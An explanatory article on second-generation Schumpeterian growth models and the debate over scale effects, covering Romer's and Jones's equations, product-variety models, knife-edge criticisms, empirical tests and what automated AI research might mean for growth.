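# Second-Generation Schumpeterian Growth Models, the Scale-Effects Debate and AI

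## What is the scale-effects problem, and how do Romer and Jones treat it?

Second-generation Schumpeterian growth models try to explain why income per person in rich countries keeps rising, and why the pace has changed so little in more than a century. They are named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who described capitalism as a process of "creative destruction" in which new products and methods replace old ones. Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and several others developed these models in the late 1990s because earlier models wrongly predicted that growth speeds up whenever more people do research. The number of researchers has multiplied since 1950, but growth has not sped up. Economists call this prediction a scale effect, and they have argued for three decades about how to remove it from the models. The debate now matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI),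 which may quickly add a great deal of research effort.

### Ideas and machines

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it, and non-rival if it does not. A lathe is rival, but its design is non-rival because every workshop in the world can use it at once. Romer (1989), in *Endogenous Technological Change* (usually cited by its 1990 journal publication date), built a theory of growth on this distinction. Romer compares a design with a skill such as the ability to add. Training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, while copying a design costs next to nothing compared with creating it. Designs can also accumulate without limit, whereas a person's skills are lost when that person dies.

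Romer imagines a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If it had instead spent 20,000 hours on engineering, it could have designed a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories could make. Doubling every input would then triple the total storage produced, because the firm would make twice as many drives and each would hold 50% more. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

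A firm in this position cannot sell its drives at the cost of making each one, because it would never recover the cost of the design. So in Romer's model the owner of a design has a monopoly on the product and charges a markup. Free entry limits profits, because new firms enter until the expected profit from a new product just covers the cost of creating it.

Income per person depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) compares a computer with a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but a team has to write the program only once. If output is technology times the number of workers making goods, then output per person is technology times the share of people making goods. When that share is steady, income per person grows at the same rate as technology. Technology comes from people looking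 for ideas, which is why the size of the research workforce matters in growth theory.

### Romer's equation

In simplified notation, Romer's equation for technology is

Ȧ/A = δR

A is the level of technology and Ȧ is the amount it rises in a year, so Ȧ/A is its growth rate. R is the number of researchers, and δ measures how productive each of them is. If 100,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, then 200,000 produce 4% and a million produce 20%.

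The equation relies on the strong assumption that output per engineer rises in exact proportion to the stock of knowledge. In Romer's account, an engineer today has the same training as one a hundred years ago but gets more done by drawing on a century of solved problems. A research staff of fixed size can keep technology growing at a fixed percentage forever only if this relationship is exactly proportional. Romer chose the proportional form for "analytical convenience" and acknowledged that a weaker one was possible.

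Romer measured R in units of human capital, meaning education and training, and warned that a large population is not enough for growth. A big home market in China or India was therefore no substitute for trade with the rest of the world. Two other first-generation models, one by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt and one by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, treat innovation as successive improvements in product quality, whereas Romer treats it as growth in the number of products, but they arrive at an equation of the same form. In all three models, a government can permanently raise the growth rate by subsidizing research.

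The strong scale effect is the prediction that a larger population or research workforce permanently raises the growth rate of income per person. The first models held the workforce constant, which concealed the effect. Dinopoulos and Şener (2007) point out in *New Directions in Schumpeterian Growth Theory* that when population grows in these models, the growth rate itself rises exponentially without limit.

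### The evidence against it

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, began by imagining an economist in 1929 who drew a trend line through US income per person since 1880 and extended it to 1987. The forecast would have been only about 5% too high. Growth averaged 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75% from 1929 to 1987. From 1950 to 1987, a period that leaves out the Depression and the war, it averaged 1.91%.

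The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. According to Romer's equation, this should have raised growth from 2% to something like 10%. In Japan the number rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987, but total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) grew more slowly.

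The growth figures are less precise than they look. Jones's 95% confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–87 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88, so growth could have doubled without the test detecting it. This imprecision does little to help Romer's equation, which predicts a rise several times larger.

Ideas cross borders, so a single country might be the wrong unit of analysis. Jones considered this and found that it made no difference, because research employment rose strongly in France, Germany, Japan and the United States. A later count in *Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) adds Britain and shows total research employment rising more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993.

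The count of researchers is less certain. Official statistics leave out much that is arguably research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm, and Jones conceded in 2021 that a correct measure might show no rise in the share of people doing research. But because the labor force has grown, even a constant share means a growing number of researchers, and Romer's equation still implies accelerating growth. To save the equation, one would need some other force that lowered growth at the same exponential pace at which research raised it, and nobody has a good candidate.

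### Jones's equation

In a companion paper, Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits the evidence. The change is in the equation for ideas, which in its general form is

Ȧ = δR^λ A^φ, with φ below 1

The exponent λ allows for duplication. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas in a given year; if it is lower, they find less than twice as many because some of them are pursuing the same discovery. The exponent φ captures how past discoveries affect present research. A positive φ means that they help, as calculus helped physics. A negative φ means that they make new ideas harder to find, because the easiest ones are already taken. Romer's equation is the special case in which both exponents equal 1. For φ this is a knife-edge condition, a requirement that a parameter equal one exact value. With a fixed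 number of researchers, growth eventually fades if φ is even slightly below 1 and keeps accelerating if it is slightly above.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δR^λ / A^(1−φ)

For growth to stay constant, the top and bottom of this fraction have to grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of R. The bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of technology, g. Over a long enough period the number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population, whose growth rate is n, because the share of people in research cannot pass 100%. So λn = (1−φ)g, and

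g = λn/(1−φ)

Economists call such a model semi-endogenous. Growth still comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

This formula has no term for research policy. If a subsidy doubles the share of workers who do research, R jumps and growth rises with it. But because technology is now advancing faster, the denominator of the fraction grows faster than the numerator until growth falls back to λn/(1−φ). Income ends up permanently higher than it would have been without the subsidy, but grows at the same rate as before. In Romer's model, the same subsidy would double growth permanently.

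How much this matters in practice depends on how long growth takes to fall back to its long-run rate, which varies greatly with φ. Jones considers an economy growing at 2% whose long-run rate is 1%. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, which roughly fits the US economy as a whole, growth falls halfway, to 1.5%, in 14 years. With φ at 0.8, an estimate for computer chips, it takes 203 years. A boost that fades this slowly is permanent for most purposes, and Jones (1998), in *Growth*, accepts that Romer's model should do reasonably well if φ is close to 1.

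The two models also differ in what happens when the population stops growing. In Jones's model, n is then zero and so is long-run growth. Technology keeps improving, but each further percentage point takes longer than the last. With λ at 1 and φ at −2, an economy that starts at 2% growth with a fixed research staff slows to 0.5% after fifty years and 0.3% after a hundred. In Romer's model, the same economy grows at 2% forever. If the population shrinks, both models end in stagnation, because the number of researchers falls toward zero and technology levels off. This case matters because fertility in the high-income countries as a group is already below replacement level.

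Taken literally, Jones's model implies slow long-run growth for the United States even without a shrinking population. If λ/(1−φ) is 1/3 and population grows at 1% a year, long-run growth is a third of a percent, against the 2% Americans are used to. Jones explains the gap by gains that cannot go on forever: more years of schooling, a rising share of the workforce in research, more women in paid work, and less discrimination in who gets which job. In this accounting, population growth supplied only about 0.3 of the 2 percentage points since the 1950s. The explanation is coherent but awkward, because it requires several temporary gains with separate causes to add up to a growth rate that hardly changed for generations.

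Jones's model still has a weak scale effect, in which a larger population raises the level of income per person but not its long-run growth rate. Jones regards this effect as practically inseparable from non-rivalry. If everyone can use the same idea, and more people find more ideas, income per person should be higher in a world with more people.

### What happens if the population doubles

Two hypothetical economies are each growing at 2% a year. One follows Romer's equation, and the other follows Jones's with λ = 1 and φ = −2. The population of each then doubles overnight, while the share of people in research stays the same.

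In Romer's economy, growth goes from 2% to 4% and stays there.

In Jones's economy, growth is δR/A³. R has doubled, so growth is also 4% on the first day. But A³ is now rising faster than it would have without the extra people, which lowers growth again. Growth is back at 2% once A³ is twice what it would otherwise have been. A is then higher by a factor of the cube root of 2, or 1.26, and income per person is about 26% higher.

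| Years after the doubling | Growth, Romer | Extra income per person, Romer | Growth, Jones | Extra income per person, Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| 10 | 4% | 22% | 2.8% | 13% |
| 20 | 4% | 49% | 2.4% | 19% |
| 50 | 4% | 172% | 2.1% | 25% |
| Long run | 4% | no limit | 2% | 26% |

The timetable for Jones's economy also assumes that research effort grows by 6% a year, both before and after the doubling, which is the rate needed for steady 2% growth with these exponents. If research effort grew more slowly, the boost would take longer to wear off, but the final gain would still be 26%. Any other pair of exponents with λ/(1−φ) equal to 1/3 would give the same final gain.

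The two economies look fairly similar for the first ten years after the jump, so it would be hard to tell from a decade of noisy growth figures which equation was right. By year fifty, one economy is nearly three times as rich as it would have been without the jump, and the other is a quarter richer.

### Why this matters for AI

Research effort could grow much faster than a country's population if machines can do the work of researchers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, although tasks that machines cannot yet do will hold back the gains for some time.

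Suppose AI caused a one-time tenfold increase in effective research effort. In Romer's model, growth would rise from 2% to 20% a year and stay there. In Jones's model, with the ratio at 1/3, technology would end up a little more than twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been, and growth would return to its old rate. A research workforce of machines might also keep expanding. Its growth rate would then replace n in Jones's formula, and long-run growth would no longer depend on human population growth.

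By contrast, in second-generation models such as the one in Young's *Growth without Scale Effects*, a larger economy develops more products and spreads its researchers across them. The effect of ten times the research effort therefore depends on how many new products come with it.

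## How does a growing range of products keep growth constant?

Second-generation models include two forms of research. Vertical innovation makes an existing product better or cheaper to produce. Horizontal innovation adds a new product line, meaning a good and the research devoted to improving it. Each new line needs its own researchers, so an economy that keeps adding lines can employ more and more researchers without improving any single product faster.

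Young took this idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator who wrote in the 1930s about the history of merchant shipping. Gilfillan noticed that inventors tend to meet one need with many devices. James Watt designed a linkage to guide the piston rod of a steam engine, and Gilfillan found a 1901 book that described 20 ways to do the same job. Another book described 18 radically different methods of contraception. Young reasoned that a larger market might produce more of these alternatives instead of faster progress on any one of them.

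### From a larger market to more products

Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year on 10,000 products, or $10 million on each. After paying for production, each firm keeps a quarter of its sales, or $2.5 million. Developing and improving the product also costs $2.5 million, which includes the salaries of ten researchers. Firms break even, so nobody has a reason to enter the market.

Then the population doubles, and total spending doubles with it. Sales per product rise to $20 million and the margin to $5 million, twice what a product line costs to run. The profit attracts new firms. They bring new products, because a firm that copied an existing one would have to share the market with a rival. Entry continues until there are 20,000 products. Sales per product are then back at $10 million, and firms break even again.

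A firm hires researchers because a better product will sell more, and how much more depends on the size of that product's market. Each market is now the same size as before the doubling, so each firm still employs ten researchers. The economy has 200,000 researchers instead of 100,000, but they work on twice as many products. *Steady endogenous growth with population and R & D inputs growing* (Howitt, 1999) describes this process as a fragmentation of demand, which keeps the reward for any one innovation from rising with population. In *Schumpeterian growth, innovation, and the firm*, Peretto says that growth depends on the scale of the firm, not the economy.

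### The growth formula

Four equations are enough to describe the mechanism:

y ∝ M^(1/(θ−1)) · Q

Q̇/Q = δ(R/M)^σ

R = sL

M = κL

Income per person, y, depends on the number of product lines M and on their average quality Q. Quality grows faster with more researchers per line, R/M. The exponent σ lies between 0 and 1 and allows for diminishing returns, while δ again measures how productive researchers are. A share s of the population L does research. In the last equation, free entry fixes the number of lines per person at κ.

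Economists usually assume that a person who consumes M products in equal amounts x gets a benefit of M^(θ/(θ−1)) · x, where θ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily buyers swap one product for another. If the total amount consumed is X, then x is X/M and the benefit is M^(1/(θ−1)) · X, so more variety raises the benefit even when the total stays the same. Doubling the number of products doubles the benefit when θ is 2. It adds 26% when θ is 4 and only 7% when θ is 11, because the new products are so similar to the old ones.

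To find the growth rate, divide the third equation by the fourth. Population cancels out, which leaves R/M = s/κ. Research per line is the same in a large economy as in a small one, and quality grows at the constant rate δ(s/κ)^σ. The number of lines grows at the same rate as population, n. Adding the two sources of growth gives

g = n/(θ−1) + δ(s/κ)^σ

The first term is growth from variety, and the second is growth from quality. If population grows at 1% a year and θ is 4, variety contributes a third of a percentage point of growth. In an economy that grows at 2%, quality must account for the other 1.67 points.

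Trade data also suggest that variety contributes the smaller share of growth. Aghion and Howitt's textbook chapter *Product Variety* (2008) describes a study by Broda, Greenfield and Weinstein of trade among 73 countries from 1994 to 2003. In the median developed country, new imported varieties added about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth of around 2%. The study leaves out new products made at home, so the full contribution of variety is probably larger.

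### Doubling the population, and stopping its growth

The previous section described what happens under Romer's equation and under Jones's when the population doubles in an economy growing at 2%. In the second-generation model with θ = 4, the number of products also doubles, which raises income per person once, by 26%. Research per product returns to its old level, so quality keeps improving at 1.67% a year.

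The gain, a weak scale effect, is the same 26% as in Jones's economy, but it comes from a wider choice of products rather than more advanced technology. Jones remarks that three papers in this literature have "growth without scale effects" in their titles, yet a larger population raises the level of income in all three.

Young gets a similar result from trade. When two identical economies start trading, each makes as many products as before but exchanges half of its output for half of the other's. People in both countries consume twice as many products but less of each. They are better off, but their incomes grow no faster.

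If population stops growing, n is zero and the variety term disappears, but the economy in the example continues to grow at 1.67% a year forever. In Jones's model, growth would fade toward zero. If population shrinks by 1% a year, the closing of product lines takes a third of a percentage point off annual growth, but the remaining researchers move to the remaining lines and the economy still grows at 1.33%. Both Romer's model and Jones's end in stagnation in this case.

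This result depends on how products enter and leave the market. In Young's model, a firm must pay a fixed cost in every period to stay in business, so the number of products can settle at a level that the population supports. In Aghion and Howitt's (1998) textbook *Endogenous Growth Theory*, as Dinopoulos and Şener summarize it, every person instead has the same small chance of creating a new product by imitating an existing one. If one person in 100,000 does so each year and population grows at 1%, the number of products settles at one per thousand people. But if population stops growing and old products never disappear, imitators keep adding products while the number of researchers stays the same. Research per product then falls toward zero, and so does growth. Growth stays constant in this case only if old products disappear at a steady rate.

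### What the founding papers added

The founding papers give product variety the same role but differ in who does the research, how hard it is to improve a product, and whether governments can affect growth.

Young assumes steeply diminishing returns within each product line. The cost of running a line rises exponentially with the size of the improvement the firm aims for. If aiming for a 10% improvement instead of none doubles the cost, aiming for 20% doubles it again. Firms stop where a slightly larger improvement would raise costs by the same percentage as revenue, and in Young's model this point does not depend on population size. The economist Philip Trammell notes in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* that a larger population can then do useful research only if the range of products widens.

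In Peretto's models, established firms accumulate knowledge in house and use it to cut their own production costs. In the first-generation model of Aghion and Howitt, by contrast, outsiders invent a better product and drive out the old producer. Peretto (1998), in *Technological Change and Population Growth*, finds that a larger population brings in more firms, which disperses research among them and cancels the strong scale effect. A change in population size affects growth only temporarily. In Peretto (1999), firms are few enough to react to one another, so the number of firms determines both how concentrated the market is and how large each firm becomes.

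Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson developed the approach further in *Schumpeterian Growth without Scale Effects* (1998). Howitt showed that growth can stay constant while both population and the resources used in research keep increasing. Aghion and Howitt's 1998 textbook also combined research with capital accumulation, the main subject of older growth theory.

Paul Segerstrom's *Endogenous Growth Without Scale Effects* (1998) belongs with Jones's work, although economists sometimes list it with the papers discussed here. Its model is semi-endogenous because research in each industry gets harder as more of it accumulates.

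Research subsidies raise long-run growth in only some second-generation models, though Jones describes these models as restoring the power of policy to change it. In the formula above, growth depends on s/κ, the ratio of the research share to the number of lines per person. A subsidy that draws more people into research therefore raises growth only if the number of lines rises by a smaller proportion. Howitt finds that research subsidies do raise growth. In Young's model, refunding a fixed share of every firm's research costs attracts new firms until the extra researchers are all working on extra products, so income rises but growth does not. Only a subsidy that favors larger improvements would make products improve faster. Segerstrom's *The Long-Run Growth Effects of R&D Subsidies* (1998) finds that in a model with both vertical and horizontal research, a permanent subsidy lowers long-run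 growth for a wide range of parameter values.

### The knife-edge criticism

Population cancels out of the formula only because the number of lines is exactly proportional to it. In 1999 Jones asked what happens if the relationship is M = κL^β, where β can take any value. Research per line becomes

R/M = (s/κ)L^(1−β)

Quality growth is constant only if β = 1, when the number of product lines grows at the same rate as population. If β is below 1, the number of lines grows more slowly than population, so research per line rises without limit and the strong scale effect returns. If β is above 1, the number of lines grows faster than population and research per line falls toward zero. Quality growth then fades, and long-run growth is βn/(θ−1), which depends on population growth much as in Jones's model.

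The second condition is that a product's rate of quality growth does not depend on the quality it has already reached, so a team of ten improves an advanced product by the same percentage as a primitive one. This is Romer's knife-edge assumption that φ equals 1, applied to each product line separately.

Jones worked out what happens in each combination when population is growing:

| | φ below 1 | φ = 1 | φ above 1 |
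|---|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | Growth depends on population growth | Strong scale effect | Growth explodes |
| β = 1 | Growth depends on population growth | Constant growth, with or without population growth | Growth explodes |
| β above 1 | Growth depends on population growth | Growth depends on population growth | Growth explodes or depends on population growth |

The second-generation result holds only if two parameters take exact values. Romer's model requires an exact value for only one parameter, and Jones's requires only that φ be below 1.

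How much this matters depends on the time span. In the economy above, with quality growth of 1.67%, population growth of 1% and σ at 1, quality growth after a century would be 1.84% if β were 0.9 and 1.51% if β were 1.1. Nobody could reliably detect such a small change in real growth figures. With β at 0.5, quality growth would reach 2.75%, a change much easier to detect. So β has to be close to 1 for the model to describe a century of steady growth, but it does not have to equal 1 exactly. Jones accepts that the model probably describes growth well if both parameters are near 1. Small departures from 1 would show up sooner if the population grew quickly, and over a long enough period they would always dominate.

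One reason to expect β to be near 1 is that a market twice the size has room for twice as many products, if the cost of developing a new one doesn't depend on how many already exist. Jones notes that β departs from 1 when existing products make new ones easier or harder to create. Young considers an extreme case in which the cost of a new product falls in proportion to the number already on the market. The range of products then keeps growing even with a constant population, and it grows faster in a larger economy, so the strong scale effect returns. Young calls the exact absence of a scale effect a "knife-edge case" but considers it a reasonable middle case, since the effect could be positive or negative.

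The two conditions require past research to help future research on the same product in full proportion, without making new products any easier to invent. Neither assumption is absurd, but it is hard to see why knowledge would be so useful for improving an existing product and of no use for inventing a new one.

### Replies to the criticism

Dinopoulos and Şener think that Jones and other critics make too much of the problem. Economists routinely assume constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input exactly doubles output, and this is a knife-edge condition too. They also point out that proportionality between products and population follows from the decisions of profit-seeking firms, whereas semi-endogenous models assume that research gets harder as technology advances. This is a fair defense of β = 1 but a much weaker one of φ = 1, which does not follow from free entry.

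Some models relax the conditions. In Peretto and Smulders's *Specialization, Knowledge Dilution, and Scale Effects in an IO-based Growth Model*, knowledge spills over between firms through networks. A larger economy may at first grow faster or slower, but this effect vanishes as the economy develops. Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003) argue that innovation can drive growth under more general conditions than the critics suppose. In Horii's (2025) model, real GDP can keep growing under conditions less strict than the usual knife-edge ones.

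*Robust endogenous growth* (Peretto, 2018) responds most directly to the demand for exact proportionality. In its model, output can rise more than in proportion to the knowledge that drives growth, and growth still settles at a constant rate. The result holds for a "thick set" of parameter values, and the economy approaches its steady rate from any starting point. *Super-robust endogenous growth* (Massari and Peretto, 2026) extends the argument to increasing, constant and decreasing returns.

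Their explanation again relies on the entry of new firms. Suppose that every firm doubles its knowledge and that total output, because of increasing returns, rises by a factor of 2.2. If the number of firms were fixed, each firm's sales would also rise by a factor of 2.2. The reward for research would then grow faster than knowledge, and growth would accelerate. But higher profits attract new firms. With 10% more firms, sales per firm only double, in line with knowledge, and the incentive to do research returns to its original level. If returns are decreasing and output rises by a factor of only 1.8, lower profits reduce the number of firms by 10%, and sales per firm again double. In both cases, changes in market share offset the increasing or decreasing returns in the whole economy, so each firm faces constant returns.

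In this account the number of products responds to knowledge as well as to population, so constant growth doesn't require the assumption that returns are exactly constant. But new firms must be able to enter the market. If established firms could keep them out, market shares would not adjust, and growth could speed up or fade. Trammell thinks both models avoid the knife-edge problem, but in doing so make these theories easier to criticize for implying far too many products.

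Massari and Peretto also predict that an economy far from its steady growth rate closes the gap more slowly than one nearby if returns to knowledge are increasing, and faster if they are decreasing. In both cases, equally large good and bad shocks don't cancel out, so the size and frequency of shocks affect average growth over the long run. The process reduces to one equation for the growth of GDP per person, in which the coefficient on the squared growth rate shows whether returns are increasing or decreasing. Massari and Peretto estimated this equation on a panel of countries since the Industrial Revolution and found increasing returns to firms' knowledge.

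If this estimate is right, the simpler models with exactly constant returns are wrong about the economy as a whole, and steady growth depends on the balancing effect of entry. The estimate is weaker evidence for the theory itself, because Massari and Peretto infer the returns from how quickly growth rates recover, which is valid only if their model describes that recovery correctly. Growth rates could also recover at uneven speeds for reasons unrelated to product entry, such as wars or financial crises.

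## Do the evidence and the theory's own implications support it?

Steady growth alongside a rising number of researchers fits both the second-generation models and Jones's, so testing them requires a prediction on which they differ. In a second-generation model, productivity grows steadily as long as research per product line stays constant, whereas in Jones's model it does so only if the number of researchers keeps growing at a steady rate.

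### Tests that favor the second-generation account

Nobody counts product lines, so economists use substitutes. In *Scale effects in endogenous growth theory*, Laincz and Peretto (2006) used the number of establishments (single workplaces such as a factory or a shop) in the United States from 1964 to 2001. Total employment and the number of research workers both rose, but they found no long-run trend in either figure per establishment. Growth was higher when there were more research workers per establishment, and almost unrelated to how fast employment or the research workforce was growing. These results match the theory if establishments are a fair substitute for product lines. The substitute is rough because a factory that makes ten products counts as one establishment, and so does a barber's shop that does no research.

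*Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D* (Ha and Howitt, 2006) covers the years from 1950 to 2000. The number of researchers in the G5 countries (France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) grew throughout, but its growth rate fell by more than two-thirds. In Jones's model, US productivity growth should eventually have fallen too, but it averaged 1.4% a year with no trend and picked up after 1975. US research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP in every year from 1957 to 2000, the kind of stability that second-generation models require.

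Ha and Howitt also tested for cointegration, which exists when two series both drift over time but any gap between them eventually closes. If Jones is right, productivity and the number of researchers should be cointegrated, whereas second-generation models imply that research spending and GDP should be. Ha and Howitt found cointegration only between research spending and GDP.

They then fitted each model to data up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995 and forecast productivity from there to 2000. Jones's model did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, with an average error about twice as large, because it kept predicting a slowdown that did not happen. Over the whole period, though, neither model fitted the data much better than a straight line.

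The result depends partly on what counts as research. Without space and defense projects, which made up more than half of US research in some years, the share of GDP spent on research rose steadily, and growth in the research workforce slowed only slightly. Ha and Howitt acknowledge that these trends fit Jones's model better. They include military research because the modern computer and aircraft industries grew partly out of it, and they report that the cointegration and forecast tests favor the second-generation account with or without it.

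In *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, Madsen (2008) applied similar methods to international data and found strong evidence that research effort moves with the size of the economy, but only weak evidence that productivity moves with research effort. Productivity usually grew faster when research was larger relative to the economy, while the growth rate of research effort made little difference.

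For a time, the evidence seemed to settle the question in the theory's favor. Ji and Seater (2016) wrote in *The Dance of the Dynamics* that the theory had "received strong empirical support", and Steven Bond-Smith took the same view in his survey, *The decades-long dispute over scale effects in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2019).

### Tests that favor Jones

Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviews 17 of these studies. Nine favor the second-generation account, one favors Jones's model, and three support a mixture of the two. Three others contradict every version, and one counts against Jones's model without supporting an alternative. But Herzer finds at least one serious flaw in every study.

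The most damaging problem concerns the claim that research effort has been stable relative to the size of the economy. The share of American workers who do research roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993. Even so, when Herzer ran the usual statistical test with one year of past data, the series appeared to keep returning to a stable level. With four years of past data, it did not.

The records also have gaps that can distort the results. One official count of US scientists and engineers in research lacks figures for eleven of the years between 1955 and 1982, and several studies filled such gaps by interpolation. Errors in the interpolated figures can hide a real link between researchers and productivity, which biases the test against Jones's model. Even a solid correlation between research intensity and growth would not rule out that model, because a rising share of people in research temporarily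 speeds up growth in it too.

Herzer's own tests, which use data without interpolated gaps for the United States and 19 other OECD countries from 1980 to 2014, provide strong evidence for Jones's model. Kruse-Andersen (2023), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, reached a similar result with US data from 1953 to 2018. Kruse-Andersen built a general model that contains the competing accounts as special cases and estimated how productivity, research intensity and employment move together over the long run. The estimates count against the second-generation version and suggest that innovations get harder to achieve as technology advances. An earlier version of the paper, with data ending in 2014, found the same.

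The extra years matter because Ha and Howitt's main complaint was that Jones's model predicted a slowdown that had not arrived by 2000. US productivity growth has slowed since then, and Kruse-Andersen forecasts that the slowdown will continue for decades.

All of these tests are weak because Jones's model can adjust very slowly. In the earlier example of an economy slowing from 2% growth toward 1%, growth after fifty years is 1.1% if φ is −2, but still 1.8% if φ is 0.8. Ordinary fluctuations would hide a drop of only 0.2 percentage points. Fifty years of data can therefore count against a version of Jones's model with φ far below 1, but hardly against one with φ near 1. Ha and Howitt concede that if the whole half-century was a period of transition, the available data cannot test the model's long-run predictions.

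### Research productivity within single products

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research productivity for particular products, industries and firms. For most products, they divided the growth rate by the number of researchers. In the simplest second-generation models, φ equals 1 within a product line, so research productivity there should stay constant.

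Computer chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start. Research productivity fell by about 7% a year. For new drugs, research effort rose ninefold between 1970 and the mid-2010s, while research productivity fell by a factor of five. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat kept growing fairly steadily, but only with much more research, and research productivity fell by about 5% a year. Among publicly traded American firms, it fell by around 10% a year.

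This evidence is harder to dismiss than the national tests because it does not depend on a proxy for the number of product lines or on a choice of lags. It contradicts the φ = 1 condition at the level where second-generation models apply it.

### New products as a fresh start

In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) accept the finding and build it into a second-generation model. They give the example of film cameras, which developed from simple boxes into sophisticated single-lens reflex models until there was little left to improve. The digital camera then opened up new work on sensors, image processing and software, so photography kept improving.

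In the model, new firms do research to create products, and established firms do development to improve them. Any firm can run out of ideas, after which its product stops improving. Other products keep getting better, so this one falls behind and leaves the market once its quality drops below a fixed fraction of the average. New products enter at that level, with plenty of room for improvement.

Improving a product also takes more labor as it pulls ahead of the rest. With θ at 4, a product that is 26% better than average needs twice the labor to keep improving at the same pace. Research productivity measured for a single successful product would therefore fall even while the whole economy grew steadily.

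The result depends on two assumptions. One is that the starting quality of new products rises in step with the average quality of existing ones. For example, the maker of a new kind of camera can use what others have learned about lenses. Without this assumption, every new product would start from the same low level, and the gains on an old product would be lost when it left the market, so average quality would stall. Growth would then come only from variety, which depends on population growth, and the economy would behave much like the one in Jones's model.

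The other assumption is that the cost of entry rises with productivity, because creating a product takes a fixed amount of labor and wages rise as the economy becomes more productive. If entry costs grew faster than profits, the number of firms would lag behind population, and the strong scale effect would return.

Aghion and colleagues cite evidence that both the starting quality of new products and the cost of entry have risen. Recent generations of American factories are more productive than earlier ones, and revenue per firm rises with productivity, both over time and across US states. If higher revenue means higher profit, free entry implies that entry costs have risen too. But the factory evidence shows only that starting quality rises, while the model needs it to rise in exact proportion to average quality. If new products started a little further behind the average each decade, quality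 growth would eventually slow. This requirement of exact proportionality is the φ = 1 condition again, applied to a product's starting quality instead of its later improvement.

Aghion and colleagues matched the model to data on US establishments from 2015 to 2019, with income per person growing at 2% and population at 1%. Development by established firms contributes 1.78 percentage points of growth and variety contributes 0.33. The net entry of new products subtracts 0.11 because they start below average quality. If population growth stops, the gain from variety and the loss from net entry both disappear, so growth falls by 0.22 points to 1.78%. They present these figures as an illustration, not a rigorous estimate.

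Their model shows that research productivity can fall within every product without slowing the economy. Testing whether new products restore it would require data that follow many products from launch to exit, and Aghion and colleagues leave that work to others. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell agrees that, for this reason, Bloom and colleagues did not settle the debate. He still guesses that the growing difficulty of research accounts for most of the long decline in progress per unit of research effort.

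### Would fewer products mean faster growth?

In the camera model, a 10% subsidy for creating new products lowers long-run growth by about 0.43 percentage points, because the extra products take sales from existing ones and weaken the incentive to improve them. If adding products slows growth, removing them should speed it up. Trammell made this into an objection to second-generation models in general, in a paper first called "Endogenous Growth and Excess Variety". Stanford posted it in February 2026 as *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects*.

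The compact model from the previous section is enough to show the problem. Take θ = 4 and σ = 1, with quality growing at 1% a year and no population growth. Now halve the number of products and move the researchers to those that remain. The loss of variety cuts income by 21%. But each product has twice as many researchers, so quality grows at 2%, and after about 23 years income is back where it would have been. After a century it is more than twice as high as it would have been with the full range of products. Deeper cuts pay off sooner:

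| Products kept | Immediate loss of income | Quality growth afterwards | Years to recover the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 21% | 2% | 23 |
| A quarter | 37% | 4% | 15 |
| A tenth | 54% | 10% | 9 |

If the range of products could shrink without limit and researchers could switch fields instantly, the economy could produce unlimited output in an arbitrarily short time. Real economies have a finite number of products, and a chemist needs time to become a chip designer. Even so, Trammell calculates that under standard assumptions, permanently shrinking variety to early modern levels would be worth the same as a roughly 100-fold rise in income.

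Trammell considers this implausible, since any country, and perhaps even a large firm or foundation, could have tried it by funding research on a narrower range of goods. A market would not do this on its own, because each innovator needs a monopoly on a separate product to recover the cost of research. But a government that could make its citizens many times richer this way would have had a strong reason to try.

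Trammell doubts that changing the formula for variety would save the theory. The formula treats every product as an equally good substitute for every other, so enough cameras can make up for a lack of medicine. A more realistic account of what people want might imply that large cuts in variety do much more harm. But as people have their fill of existing products, they will give up more and more of them for something new, so each new product would raise real income by more than the last. To keep growth steady, a model would then need further exact assumptions, such as each new product being harder to make than the one before.

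Aghion and colleagues responded to Trammell by adding a limit to their model on how fast any product can improve. They set the limit high enough to leave the market outcome unchanged, so it only rules out extreme plans with very few products.

Davidson (2021) raised an earlier and narrower version of the objection in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*. It concerned Peretto's 2018 model, in which the entry of new firms keeps growth steady. Davidson noticed that if the range of products and total research effort were both fixed, the model would produce hyperbolic growth for most parameter values, in which growth accelerates so fast that output becomes infinite in finite time. Trammell, who credits Davidson with the lead, found that if the range of products can shrink, the problem affects Peretto's model for all parameter values and nearly every other second-generation model.

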